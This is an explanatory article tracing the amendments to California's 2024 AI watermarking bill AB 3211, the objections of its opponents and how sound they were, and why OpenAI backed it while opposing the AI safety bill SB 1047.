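# California's AB 3211: the 2024 AI watermarking bill, OpenAI's support for it, and its failure

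## What would AB 3211 have required?

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, a Democrat, introduced AB 3211 in the California Legislature in February 2024. The bill would have required companies that make generative AI to attach provenance data to what their systems produce. This data records where a piece of digital content came from and how it has changed since. Makers of cameras and phones would have had to offer provenance data as an option, and large online platforms would have had to show it to their users. The Assembly passed the bill in May without a dissenting vote, but the Senate never voted on it.

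AB 3211 went through seven versions between February and August, and they differ so much that what the bill would have required depends on the date. It was called the California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards Act (PAWS) until August 22, and the California Digital Content Provenance Standards after that. The most important versions here are those of June 10, which contained the watermarking scheme in its fullest form, and August 23, which was the last.

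AB 3211 was a response to deepfakes, AI-made audio or video in which people appear to say or do things they never said or did. In its April analysis of the bill, *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted at least 64 countries holding elections that year, with about 49% of the world's population. It also cited two recent examples of election deepfakes. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote, and he lost. In January 2024, between 5,000 and 20,000 people in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

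The committee wrote that the Slovak recording influenced the election, but its evidence was only that the recording went viral and the candidate lost. The claim in the bill's own March findings was only that this "may have been the case." The committee also conceded that nobody knew how many New Hampshire voters had stayed home. The evidence on fraud was stronger. A multinational company's Hong Kong office lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which every other participant was fake.

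The bill's sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED). In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsor" is the outside group behind it, and its "author" is the legislator who carries it. CITED is a project of California Common Cause, according to Common Cause's *Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Score Major Legislative Win*, and AB 3211 was one of several AI bills it sponsored that session. In its letter to the Senate, CITED wrote that European regulators who had worked on the EU's AI Act had helped shape the bill, and that California could drive national change while Congress did nothing.

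The Assembly committee summarized the plan in three steps: label everything that AI produces as fake, label everything that cameras and recorders produce as real, and make platforms display the labels. It saw no real alternative, because nobody can build a tool that reliably recognizes AI-made content just by examining it, so the information has to be added when the content is created.

### Ways of tracing content

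The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) lists four ways to attach provenance data to content, taken from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and cautions that none is foolproof. The bill's June 10 text drew on all four.

A watermark is information hidden in the content itself. Software adjusts the brightness of certain pixels, or the choice of words in a passage, to form a statistical pattern that people can't notice but a matching decoder can check for. Google's SynthID does this for images and, by May 2024, also for music, video and text. Because the watermark is part of the content, it can survive copying that would erase a file's attached data. But the Assembly committee noted that screenshot tools, file compression and programs like Photoshop remove watermarks fairly easily. Someone can also falsely mark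 a real photograph as AI-generated by running it through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else.

Short pieces of content are especially hard to watermark. The committee imagined a text watermark that consists of using the word "banana" ten times. No one would notice it in a document of tens of thousands of words, but it would take up a tenth of a 100-word note.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if anyone alters the record. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Google, Microsoft and other companies set up. OpenAI had already announced that it would add C2PA metadata to images made with ChatGPT. The record can hold much more information than a watermark, including the device, the time and the edit history. But it is separate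 from the image itself, so anyone can share a copy without it.

A digital fingerprint is a value that the maker of an AI system computes from a piece of content and stores in a database. To check an image, you compute its value and look for a match. A forger can't remove the fingerprint because it isn't in the file. But the method finds only registered content, and a heavily altered copy may no longer match.

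The remaining approach is the detector, a machine-learning model that checks content for patterns typical of AI output. The main advantage of detectors is that they need no cooperation from the company whose system made the content, but they make many errors, including flagging genuine material as AI-generated.

### The June 10 text

The June 10 version of the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) placed its heaviest duties on providers, defined as any organization or individual, regardless of size, that creates or substantially modifies a generative AI system. A provider had to place an "imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermark in everything its systems produced or significantly changed, including text. "Maximally indelible" meant as difficult to remove as state-of-the-art techniques and industry standards allowed, so a provider would not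 have violated the law merely because someone broke its watermark. If a sample was too small to hold the full record, the provider had to try to include the most important facts, first that the content was synthetic and then the provider's name.

Providers also had to give the public a free decoder that an individual could easily use to check a single item. The Assembly committee had pointed out that a forger can alter a marked image slightly, run it through the decoder, and repeat until the decoder no longer finds anything. The June 10 text gave providers no right to restrict access to the decoder.

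The bill would also have required providers to bring in outside experts for red-teaming, which means structured attempts to break a system. Before a provider released any new system, and again every year, the experts would test whether people could remove the watermarks or add false ones to genuine content. Providers would have to publish summaries and send full reports to the California Department of Technology, which would enforce the law. A provider that discovered a serious failure in its marking would have 96 hours to tell the department, and it would also have to warn other providers with similar weaknesses.

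The June 10 amendments added a requirement for "potentially deceptive content", meaning synthetic content that someone could reasonably mistake for the real thing. In addition to watermarking it, the provider's system had to store a fingerprint and provenance data for every such item in a searchable online database, without personal information. The amendments also removed an exception for existing systems. Under the April 18 text, a provider could go on offering an existing system without watermarks if it published either a decoder that was at least 99% accurate or research showing that the system could not produce convincing fakes.

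The bill also had a chatbot rule, which had little to do with watermarks. Any AI system that holds humanlike conversations, including a customer-service bot on a shop's website, would have had to tell people that it generates synthetic content and obtain their consent before the conversation began. On the telephone, it would have had to repeat the disclosure at the end of the call. In April the bill exempted chatbots whose output nobody could mistake for authentic content, but the June amendments deleted that exemption as well.

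The bill would have barred websites that host AI systems for download from offering any system that did not place maximally indelible watermarks. This rule covered open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The March 21 version was much stricter on these models, barring any system whose watermarking function other people could remove. The Assembly committee regarded this as an effective ban on open-source generative AI in California, and the April 18 amendments removed it. The June version still required providers of downloadable systems to test whether users could switch the watermarking off, but a bad result had no consequence beyond the duty to report serious failures. That version also prohibited everyone from distributing tools designed to remove watermarks.

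Makers of recording devices would have faced lighter requirements. New devices sold in California would have had to give users the option of watermarking what they recorded. The device would have had to tell users about the setting at first use, show an indicator while applying the watermark, and leave out personal information, including location, by default. For older devices bought in California, manufacturers would have had to offer a software update with the same option if technically feasible. These requirements were meant to help people show that genuine recordings were real. The Senate committee described what legal scholars call the "liar's dividend," in which a person caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist.

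The bill's rules for large online platforms applied to social networks, video-sharing and messaging services, advertising networks and search engines with at least 1 million California users in the preceding 12 months. These platforms had to label all content as fully synthetic, partially synthetic, nonsynthetic, nonsynthetic with minor modifications, or lacking a watermark, and let users click through to the underlying data. If a platform found no provenance data, it had to label the content "unknown provenance" and ask the uploader whether it was synthetic. Platforms also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find deceptive AI-written text and AI-made content without a watermark. This requirement relied on detectors, the least dependable of the four approaches.

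The bill would have required both providers and platforms to produce an annual report on the harms of synthetic content, with an independent audit. The provider rules would have started on February 1, 2025, less than eight months after the date of the bill's text. The platform rules would have started a month later, and the device rules in January 2026.

### What the August amendments changed

Most of this was gone by the end of the summer, after months of objections from technology trade groups and the privacy group Oakland Privacy. The last version of the bill is the August 23 text of the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). *AB 3211* (2024), a page where the news organization CalMatters has gathered the successive texts, shows that nearly all the changes were made on August 22.

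| Subject | June 10 text | August 23 text | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio | August 22 |
| Providers covered | Anyone who makes a generative AI system | Only those whose system can make content that would falsely appear to show real people, objects, places, entities or events | August 22 |
| The mark | A "maximally indelible" watermark | Provenance data that is "difficult to remove or disassociate" | August 22; "or disassociate" on August 23 |
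| Public checking tool | A decoder, with no right to limit access | The provider's own tool or a third party's; the provider may limit access | August 22 |
| Testing | With outside experts, before each new system and every year | Under federal guidelines, before release of each new marking method | August 22 |
| Fingerprint database | Required for potentially deceptive content | No requirement | August 22 |
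| Chatbots | Disclosure and user consent | No rule | August 22 |
| Hosting sites | Only systems that place watermarks | Only systems that let providers apply provenance data, as far as possible | August 22 |
| Platform threshold | 1 million California users in the past 12 months | 2 million unique monthly California users | August 22 |
| Platform labels | Five categories covering all content | Provenance data detected in synthetic content, plus "unknown provenance" | August 22 |
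| Annual report | Providers and platforms, with an audit | Platforms only, with no audit | August 22 |
| Start date | February 2025 to January 2026, by group | July 1, 2026, for everyone | June 24 |

The platform threshold rose by more than the change in the figures, because the way of counting users also changed. The June text counted anyone in California who used the service at some point in a year, while the August text counted unique users per month. A service that many people visit only occasionally could therefore fall below the new threshold even with well over 2 million users a year.

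The change to the mark probably mattered most. "Provenance data" in the August text could be a watermark, attached metadata or a fingerprint linked to metadata, so the law would no longer have dictated the technique. A company that already attached C2PA metadata to its images was now much closer to compliance. It is hard to say how close, because of the two words added on August 23. Metadata that disappears when someone takes a screenshot is not obviously "difficult to disassociate" from the picture. However, providers could take into account "widely accepted industry standards" on robustness, and the August text no longer required the Department of Technology to write regulations that might have settled the question.

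The August 23 amendments made two other substantive changes. They lowered the penalties, and they let providers refuse to give universities their test results where disclosure would weaken the security of the marking. The duty to share those results with universities on request had been added only a day earlier.

Several of the original duties remained. Providers still had to mark realistic content and help the public check it. The ban on removal tools now covered only those whose primary purpose was removal and whose use would be likely to deceive consumers. The device rules changed little and still included the software update for older cameras and phones. Manufacturers could already skip the update if it was not feasible, and could now also skip it if it was not secure. Users could still choose not to mark their recordings.

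The "unknown provenance" label also survived, and it applied more broadly than the rest of the August text. The bill no longer required platforms to look for unmarked AI content or question uploaders, but they would have had to put that label on any user's upload in which they could find no provenance data, whoever or whatever had made it. That would have included a holiday photograph from an old phone or a scanned drawing. The August 22 amendments also added a requirement that platforms attach their own name and the date and time of posting to the content they published, along with the words "unknown creation process" if it had arrived without provenance data.

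### Penalties

From March 21 until June 24, the bill's maximum penalty for a violation was $1 million or 5% of the violator's annual global revenue, whichever was greater. The Assembly committee calculated that a single violation could have cost Meta $6.7 billion, based on its 2023 revenue of $134 billion. The Senate Judiciary Committee called penalties on this scale "extremely excessive", and Wicks agreed to lower them. The June 24 text capped penalties at $500,000 for an intentional or grossly negligent violation and $50,000 for any other. The August 23 text cut these caps to $100,000 and $25,000.

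For Meta, then, the maximum penalty for one deliberate violation fell by a factor of 67,000 in about two months. That figure slightly overstates the reduction, because no version of the bill defined a single violation. If each unlabeled post counted as one, a large platform could still have owed an enormous amount.

### The path to the Senate floor

The bill Wicks introduced on February 16 was a placeholder that made minor wording changes to a law on website privacy policies. Amendments on March 21 added watermarking and named C2PA's standard, but the April 18 text replaced that name with "widely used industry standards." The March version would also have made platforms disable the accounts of users who posted realistic AI content without disclosing it. That provision was dropped after the Assembly committee objected on First Amendment grounds.

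According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking record, *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), three Assembly committees approved the bill without opposition, and the full Assembly passed it 62–0 on May 22, with 18 members not voting. The bill met some opposition in the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee approved it 8–2 on June 18 and the Governmental Organization Committee approved it 10–2 a week later. On August 5 the Appropriations Committee moved the bill to its suspense file, where it holds costly bills for a later decision, and on August 15 it voted 4–2 to advance the bill.

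The committee warned in its analysis that the Department of Technology might need "tens of millions of dollars annually" to carry out the bill. The department's itemized estimate was far smaller, at $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that. The committee did not reconcile the figures, but noted that outside consultants could cost two to three times as much if the state failed to hire enough AI specialists.

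The two August rewrites came within eight days of that vote. OpenAI and Adobe joined the official list of supporters between August 15 and August 25, and Campus Technology's *California AI Watermarking Bill Garners OpenAI Support* (2024) reported that Microsoft also backed the bill. On August 26 the Senate moved the bill to third reading, when senators can vote on final passage.

The Assembly's often-quoted 62–0 vote in May approved the April 18 text, which included maximally indelible watermarks, a chatbot consent rule and penalties of up to 5% of global revenue. The Senate committees voted in June and August on versions that still contained the watermark and consent provisions. No committee in either chamber voted on the much milder bill that reached the Senate floor in the last week of August.

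## What did opponents object to, and were they right?

The opponents were right about much of the June text but less of the August text. Most of their technical complaints concerned requirements that Wicks dropped on August 22. The remaining dispute was mainly over cameras, confidential test reports and labels on ordinary content, and the opponents still had a good case on those points. Several of them also attacked wording that earlier amendments had deleted.

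### Who the opponents were

Three technology trade groups (TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and NetChoice) and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses in general, opposed the bill together from April to the end of August. They set out their case in TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), a flyer asking legislators to vote against the April 18 text. TechNet then sent a letter to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on June 11 (TechNet, 2024) and another to Wicks on August 26 (TechNet, 2024), three days after the final amendments.

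The groups said they shared the aim of making online content more trustworthy. They wanted California to leave technical standards to the federal government and, in the meantime, to rely on simple disclosure that content was AI-made. In August they acknowledged "significant progress" but proposed continuing the discussion the following year.

Oakland Privacy registered as "support if amended" in April but opposed the bill by June. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the group found the bill too broad and wanted Wicks to focus on especially troublesome content and use technology-neutral language. The August text largely met both requests, since it covered only systems that can make realistic fakes and accepted metadata and fingerprints as well as watermarks. The official list of August 25 still showed Oakland Privacy as an opponent, but that was only two days after the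 last amendments, and it is unclear whether the group had considered them.

Two commentators also wrote against the bill that summer. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, Dean Ball asked Wicks to shelve it and return the next year with a narrower one. Ball was then an AI policy analyst at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, went through the bill clause by clause, called it "stunningly terrible" and hoped Governor Gavin Newsom would veto it if it reached him.

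### Which version they were reading

Ball worked from the June 24 text, as shown by his start date of July 1, 2026, which first appeared in that version. Mowshowitz mostly quoted the April 18 text, although his definition of a large online platform comes from the June 24 text. He attacked a rule that gave providers 24 hours to report any failure in their systems. The June 10 amendments had already extended the deadline to 96 hours and limited the rule to serious failures in the marking. He also warned that Meta could face a fine of about $7 billion, but the June 24 text had capped penalties at $500,000 per violation.

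Mowshowitz's reliance on the outdated text also made one part of the bill look more lenient than it was. He hoped that an exemption would spare voice assistants such as Siri from the chatbot consent rule, but the June 10 amendments had deleted that exemption. Ball, reading the newer text, correctly concluded that people would have to click through an acknowledgment every time they started a new chat. He compared this to the cookie notices on European websites and could not see how anybody would benefit. The August 22 amendments removed the rule.

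The business groups also objected to language from outdated versions of the bill. TechNet's flyer was headed as a response to the April 18 text, but it protested that platforms would be able to record users' typing rhythm and match people to their SIM cards, and that companies would have to give data to independent researchers. That text contained none of these provisions. The June 11 letter dropped the complaints about typing and researchers but still quoted an old passage about government IDs and SIM cards.

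Opponents had a reasonable worry about privacy. The June text required platforms to let people sign their own genuine content, with options that revealed no personal information. TechNet argued that a platform can't verify that someone created a work without learning who they are. The August text dropped the signature requirement.

### Removing and forging marks

The business groups' main technical argument was that watermarking technology was immature. TechNet cited University of Maryland researchers who had broken all the watermarking methods then available and had added fake watermarks to images. It concluded that these tools help honest people label their work but do little to stop dishonest people.

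Wicks replied that "no system is perfect". She argued that watermarks, together with testing and required disclosures, would make deception much harder, and that the bill required standards to improve as technology developed. This is a fair answer to the objection that watermarks can be removed, since most people who share AI-made images have no reason to remove them, and much synthetic content would remain identifiable even if determined forgers removed theirs. It is a weaker answer to the objection that watermarks can be forged, because a false AI mark on a genuine recording would add to the "liar's dividend" that the camera rules were supposed to reduce.

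Later research supports the critics' claim that watermarks are fragile. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested an attack on seven image watermarking methods. After the attack, the detector for even the most resistant method recognized only 43% of the marked images. The attack needed no access to the detector, so the August provision that let providers restrict access to their checking tools would not have prevented it. The seven methods came from published research, though, and some companies' own watermarks may be sturdier.

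Ball argued that the bill could make deception worse, because someone could remove the watermark from a deepfake and upload it, and the platform would then label it as authentic, "presumably with a pleasant green badge." But the text he was reading required a platform that found no provenance data to label the content "unknown provenance." To get a better label, the uploader would have had to forge a mark or falsely sign the fake as genuine, which was possible but took more than removing a watermark.

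Ball's objection to the phrase "maximally indelible" was more convincing. If the industry settled on a standard by July 2026 and somebody invented a stronger method six months later, he asked, would every company have to switch, and how quickly? What would happen if the new method was worse for privacy or harder to use? The June text did not address these questions. Under the August text, providers were to take account of the quality of the content and widely accepted industry standards, which resolved most of the problem. The change reduced companies' legal risk but could not make the watermarks stronger.

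### Watermarking text

TechNet said in a flyer that no program could watermark text, so compliance would be impossible. But on May 14 Google announced that SynthID could mark AI-written text, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the announcement in its analysis. In a June 11 letter, TechNet softened its claim, writing that text watermarking was "still in its infancy" and compliance "nearly impossible", but later in the letter it repeated that platforms "cannot watermark text content."

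The flat claim was wrong by mid-May at the latest, but the softer one had some merit. Ball pointed out that ordinary editing can destroy a text watermark, often unintentionally, because people don't know which words carry it. He also noted that the bill covered models that generate DNA sequences. These are text too, but changing a few letters to embed a watermark would change the organism.

Still, the June version of the bill required only a watermark as durable as the state of the art allowed. A provider could have complied by using the best available text watermark, even if it was fragile. For ordinary prose, the requirement was therefore probably possible to meet but not very useful. The August 22 amendments removed written content from the bill's scope, and TechNet did not raise the issue in its August 26 letter.

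### Content made with other companies' tools

A platform can easily mark images that people make with its own AI tools. TechNet argued that platforms could not reliably detect content made with other AI tools, and that the law should not require them to.

This argument conflates two different tasks. The first is reading a mark that another company has attached in a shared format, which Meta had already promised in February 2024 to do for images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The second is recognizing AI-made content that carries no mark, which nobody can do reliably. The June text required both, so TechNet was right to object. The August text required platforms only to display the provenance data they detected in synthetic content.

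In its August 26 letter, TechNet still objected that platforms could not scan all content and attach provenance data to it. It conceded that this might be almost feasible for images, but said it was not yet feasible for video or audio. The August text did require platforms to attach data to everything they published, but this data was little more than the platform's name and the time of posting, which a platform knows without any detection technology. The main burden would have been writing the data into millions of files a day in a standard format, and TechNet did not estimate the cost.

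The August 27 floor analysis for senators, which CalMatters reproduces, described the bill's new text but quoted TechNet's outdated argument about detecting content from other companies' tools.

A test of one video in October 2025 suggests that platforms do little to identify AI-generated content even when it carries metadata. *The Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's video generator Sora, which attaches C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description. Because the video was marked, the difficulty of recognizing unmarked fakes doesn't excuse the platforms. If the result is typical, it supports the sponsors' view that voluntary promises were not enough.

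### Open-weight models and the supposed ban

Some developers could not have provided the fingerprint database. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record everything the model produces. But as Ball explained, the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what it produces when other people run it on their own computers. The database would also have been enormous if, as Ball thought, almost any text could count as potentially deceptive.

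Ball also objected to the ban on hosting systems without watermarks. He expected it to force Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to take down most of its generative models. He noted some doubt about whether a "model" counted as a "system" under the bill. But his reading was probably correct, because the rule applied to sites that offer AI systems for download, and such sites mostly offer models.

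Mowshowitz went further and wrote that the bill would ban essentially all existing large language models. The April 18 text had two exceptions for existing systems, one requiring a 99% accurate decoder and the other requiring proof that the system could not produce convincing fakes. He argued that existing models would qualify for neither, because nobody knew how to build such a decoder and any language model worth using could write text that passes for human.

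The bill would not have banned models that companies run themselves. Its two exceptions were for systems without watermarks, and a provider could have added a watermark instead. Software can watermark text while the model is writing, so a company would not need to build a new model. For ChatGPT and similar services, the bill would have set a deadline for adding watermarks, which might have been difficult to meet.

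Mowshowitz was close to right about open-weight models. Their developers can't add anything to copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs a copy can skip the watermarking step, so the hosting rule would have kept these models off download sites in California. The later text was in one respect harsher than the one he criticized, because the June 10 amendments deleted both exceptions without replacing them, though the June 24 amendments gave everyone until July 2026.

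The August amendments resolved most of these objections. They removed the database and dropped text from the marking rules, which exempted text-only models. Most image models would probably have met the looser hosting rule, since software can attach metadata to any finished image.

The California Legislature's August 23 text would still have posed a problem for developers of open-weight image, video and audio models. They had to add provenance data to their systems' output and make it difficult to remove, even though users could run the systems without adding it. Mowshowitz had asked who would be responsible if someone modified an open model so that it no longer added watermarks. The August text, like the earlier ones, treated anyone who substantially modified a system as a provider, which would have made that person responsible but did not clearly release the original developer.

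### What was still in dispute in late August

The business groups still wanted federal standards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told the Department of Commerce to identify methods for labeling and tracing content, and TechNet argued that California should wait for the results. CITED answered that Congress was doing nothing. The August text partly accommodated the groups by tying the required tests to guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Uniform rules would have been easier for companies to follow. But waiting was also risky, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order the groups were relying on.

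On cameras, TechNet wrote that only a handful of devices on the market could attach provenance data, and that it was unclear whether any video camera could. It proposed that each manufacturer offer at least one product with the feature, so that people who didn't want it wouldn't have to pay for it. The August text required every new recording device sold in California from July 2026 to include the option, whether or not this was feasible.

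The August text also did not define "recording device", and the June 10 amendments had deleted a definition of the manufacturers covered. Ball observed that laptop webcams, video doorbells and even fMRI brain scanners might count as recording devices. TechNet was probably right that July 2026 was too early. When Wicks brought back the camera requirement in a 2025 bill, AB 853, the Senate delayed it until January 1, 2028, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025).

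TechNet's objection about test reports was narrow and well founded. Providers still had to send the Department of Technology full reports of their tests, and those reports could help someone remove the marks. TechNet asked the bill to let providers black out sensitive details, and to add a confidentiality clause and an exemption from the Public Records Act, the state law that lets people request government documents.

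Providers could withhold sensitive reports from universities but not from the state. The August 23 text did let them withhold trade secrets, which might have covered some of the details. The August amendments also shortened the deadline for sending a report from six months to 90 days, so a company might have had to describe a weakness before fixing it. An amendment of a sentence or two could have met most of TechNet's concerns.

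The last complaint was that people would stop noticing the labels. CITED argued that labeling would let people judge for themselves what to trust. Mowshowitz could see the point of a symbol on AI-made content, but not of labeling everything else as human. The August text removed the "nonsynthetic" labels he disliked but required "unknown provenance" on any upload without readable provenance data, which in 2024 would have been most photographs and videos. People would have learned very little from a label that appeared on nearly everything, and it might even have made genuine pictures look suspicious.

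TechNet offered no evidence that people would ignore the labels. In June it warned about labels on "all AI-generated content". After the bill's text changed, it warned in August about labels on all content, "whether AI-generated or not". This was a good objection to the August text but an awkward one for TechNet, because the simple disclosure it preferred could also tire people of labels if it applied to everything made with AI.

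## Why did OpenAI back AB 3211 and oppose SB 1047?

OpenAI most likely backed AB 3211 and opposed SB 1047 because AB 3211 would have been less of a burden. By late August 2024, AB 3211 would have required little that OpenAI had not already promised to do. SB 1047, an AI safety bill before the Legislature at the same time, would have subjected the company's safety decisions to outside audits and lawsuits. OpenAI's own explanation was that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models, while states could handle narrower problems such as deepfakes. That distinction is reasonable, but some of OpenAI's arguments against SB 1047 applied equally well to AB 3211.

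### The letters of support

Three large companies came out in support of AB 3211 while the trade groups were still fighting it. *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, an August 26, 2024 Reuters article by Anna Tong, quoted a letter to Wicks from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that new technology and standards could help people "understand the origin of content they find online" and avoid mistaking photorealistic AI content for human work. He thought provenance requirements were especially important in an election year.

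Fiona Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* that TechCrunch saw similar letters from Microsoft and Adobe. Anne Perkins, Adobe's policy director, told Jackson that "today's bill" was an effective framework and that Adobe had contributed technical expertise to it. Jackson asked Microsoft for comment but quoted no reply.

The official August 25 list of supporters in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) does not include Microsoft. Besides OpenAI and Adobe, it includes two companies that were not on the June list, Digimarc and Steg.AI, which both sell digital watermarking.

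The Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association that represents Adobe and Microsoft, had criticized the bill in a letter to the chair of the Assembly privacy committee on April 9, when the March 21 text was current (BSA, 2024). Jackson reports that it objected to the range of content that companies would have to watermark, the duty to provide checking tools, and an "unworkable" system for reporting failures. ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* also lists OpenAI as a BSA member and notes that BSA did not oppose watermarks in general. BSA does not appear among the registered opponents in June or August, so it may have wanted to change the bill more than to defeat it.

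It got most of those changes. The August text no longer covered written content or required the failure reports, and it let providers send people to another company's checking tool. Jackson concluded that the amendments seemed to have satisfied the companies. The timing fits, since OpenAI and Adobe joined the list around the August 22 rewrite. But Reuters quoted only part of OpenAI's letter and did not date it, and Mowshowitz spent several days asking officials for a copy and did not get one. OpenAI could have written the letter shortly before the rewrite, perhaps knowing about the planned changes.

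### What compliance would have cost them

All three companies belonged to C2PA, which OpenAI had joined in May 2024, and OpenAI was already planning to attach C2PA metadata to images from DALL-E 3, its image generator. The August 23 text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California AB 3211 (Digital Content Provenance Standards)* (2024), accepted such signed metadata as provenance data. A C2PA record can hold all the information the text required in the mark: that the content was synthetic, who the provider was and, where feasible, the date and time and which parts were synthetic.

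Companies that shared a standard could also have shared much of the expense. A provider that used another company's marking method could rely on that company's tests, and one public checking tool could serve many providers.

OpenAI had already made a similar promise to the White House. In July 2023, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, seven companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, agreed to develop provenance systems or watermarks for AI-made audio and images. They also agreed to build tools for checking whether their own systems had made a piece of content.

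AB 3211 went further than that promise in at least one way. The 2023 commitment exempted the default voices of AI assistants, but the August text did not. ChatGPT's spoken replies would therefore probably have needed provenance data, which is harder to attach to a live conversation than to an image file. OpenAI might also have had to watermark its images, because metadata alone may not have been "difficult to remove or disassociate."

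Still, the heaviest remaining duties would have fallen on other companies. OpenAI ran no social network and made no cameras, so it would not have had to label millions of uploads as "unknown provenance" or redesign any devices. The bill would have affected Microsoft more, since it owns LinkedIn and the search engine Bing and sells computers with built-in cameras. A light compliance burden therefore explains OpenAI's support better than Microsoft's.

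### SB 1047 and OpenAI's letter against it

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024) cites an attack on the electricity grid and help with building chemical weapons as examples. The bill applied to models whose training used computing power costing more than $100 million. ANSA reported that no existing model had reached that threshold.

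Developers of such models would have had to publish a safety plan and hire outside auditors. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down, take "reasonable care" that it did not cause a catastrophe, and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers. In August, Wiener accepted several amendments proposed by the AI company Anthropic. According to ITPro, these replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and limited the power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

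OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter from Kwon to Wiener dated August 21. Kwon mainly argued that the risk of AI helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was a matter of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to manage it. He wrote that if states competed with those agencies for the few specialists available, everyone's capacity would suffer. He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California.

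Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and three bills in Congress as federal measures that OpenAI supported instead. The bills would have formally backed the new US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing, and paid for AI education. None of them would have required companies to test their models for dangerous abilities.

The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. But he explicitly disagreed with OpenAI's core argument that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks.

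| | SB 1047, final text | AB 3211, June 10 text | AB 3211, August 23 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | Mass casualties, attacks on infrastructure and similar catastrophes | Deception by AI-made content, including text | Deception by AI-made images, video and audio |
| Who is covered | Mainly developers of models with over $100 million in training compute | Providers of any size, large platforms, device makers, hosting sites | The same groups, but only providers whose systems can make realistic fakes |
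| Standard | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harm | "Maximally indelible" watermarks | Provenance data that is "difficult to remove or disassociate" |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the model's training compute cost, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater | $100,000 if deliberate or grossly negligent, otherwise $25,000 |
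| Enforcer | Attorney General, through the courts | Department of Technology | Department of Technology |
| Main supporters | AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, two former OpenAI employees | CITED, the union SEIU California | CITED, SEIU California, OpenAI, Adobe, Microsoft |
| Main opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | TechNet and allied business groups, Oakland Privacy | TechNet and allied business groups, Oakland Privacy |
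| Outcome | Passed, then vetoed | Replaced by later amendments | No Senate vote |

Anthropic is hard to place in the table because it told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs but did not endorse the bill.

Earlier that summer, Mowshowitz had compared the two bills on thezvi and judged AB 3211 far more careless. It applied even to individual hobbyists, and it required the best available technique, while SB 1047 required something close to reasonable care.

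By the end of August, AB 3211 was probably a lighter burden than SB 1047 for a company like OpenAI. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing power would have risked a $10 million penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm. The most it could have owed for one deliberate violation of AB 3211 was $100,000. The comparison is rough because AB 3211 did not require harm before the state could impose a penalty, and it did not define what counted as one violation.

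### Were the two positions consistent?

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's positions on the two bills were inconsistent. In his reading, Kwon's four pages made only one real objection to SB 1047, that California should leave the matter to the federal government. OpenAI then backed AB 3211, another California bill that would have affected AI companies everywhere. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had no particular objection to state regulation of AI, and he wanted to know whether it would support a federal law identical to SB 1047.

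In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener made the related complaint that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill." That is nearly true. Kwon objected to making the attorney general and a new state board responsible for safety plans, but this was again an objection to who would regulate. He did not name a safety measure that OpenAI considered wrong or unworkable.

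Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, accused the company of a different inconsistency. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and legislative leaders on August 22, they wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for AI regulation but opposed it now that it was "on the table." They did not discuss AB 3211 because OpenAI's support for it was not yet public.

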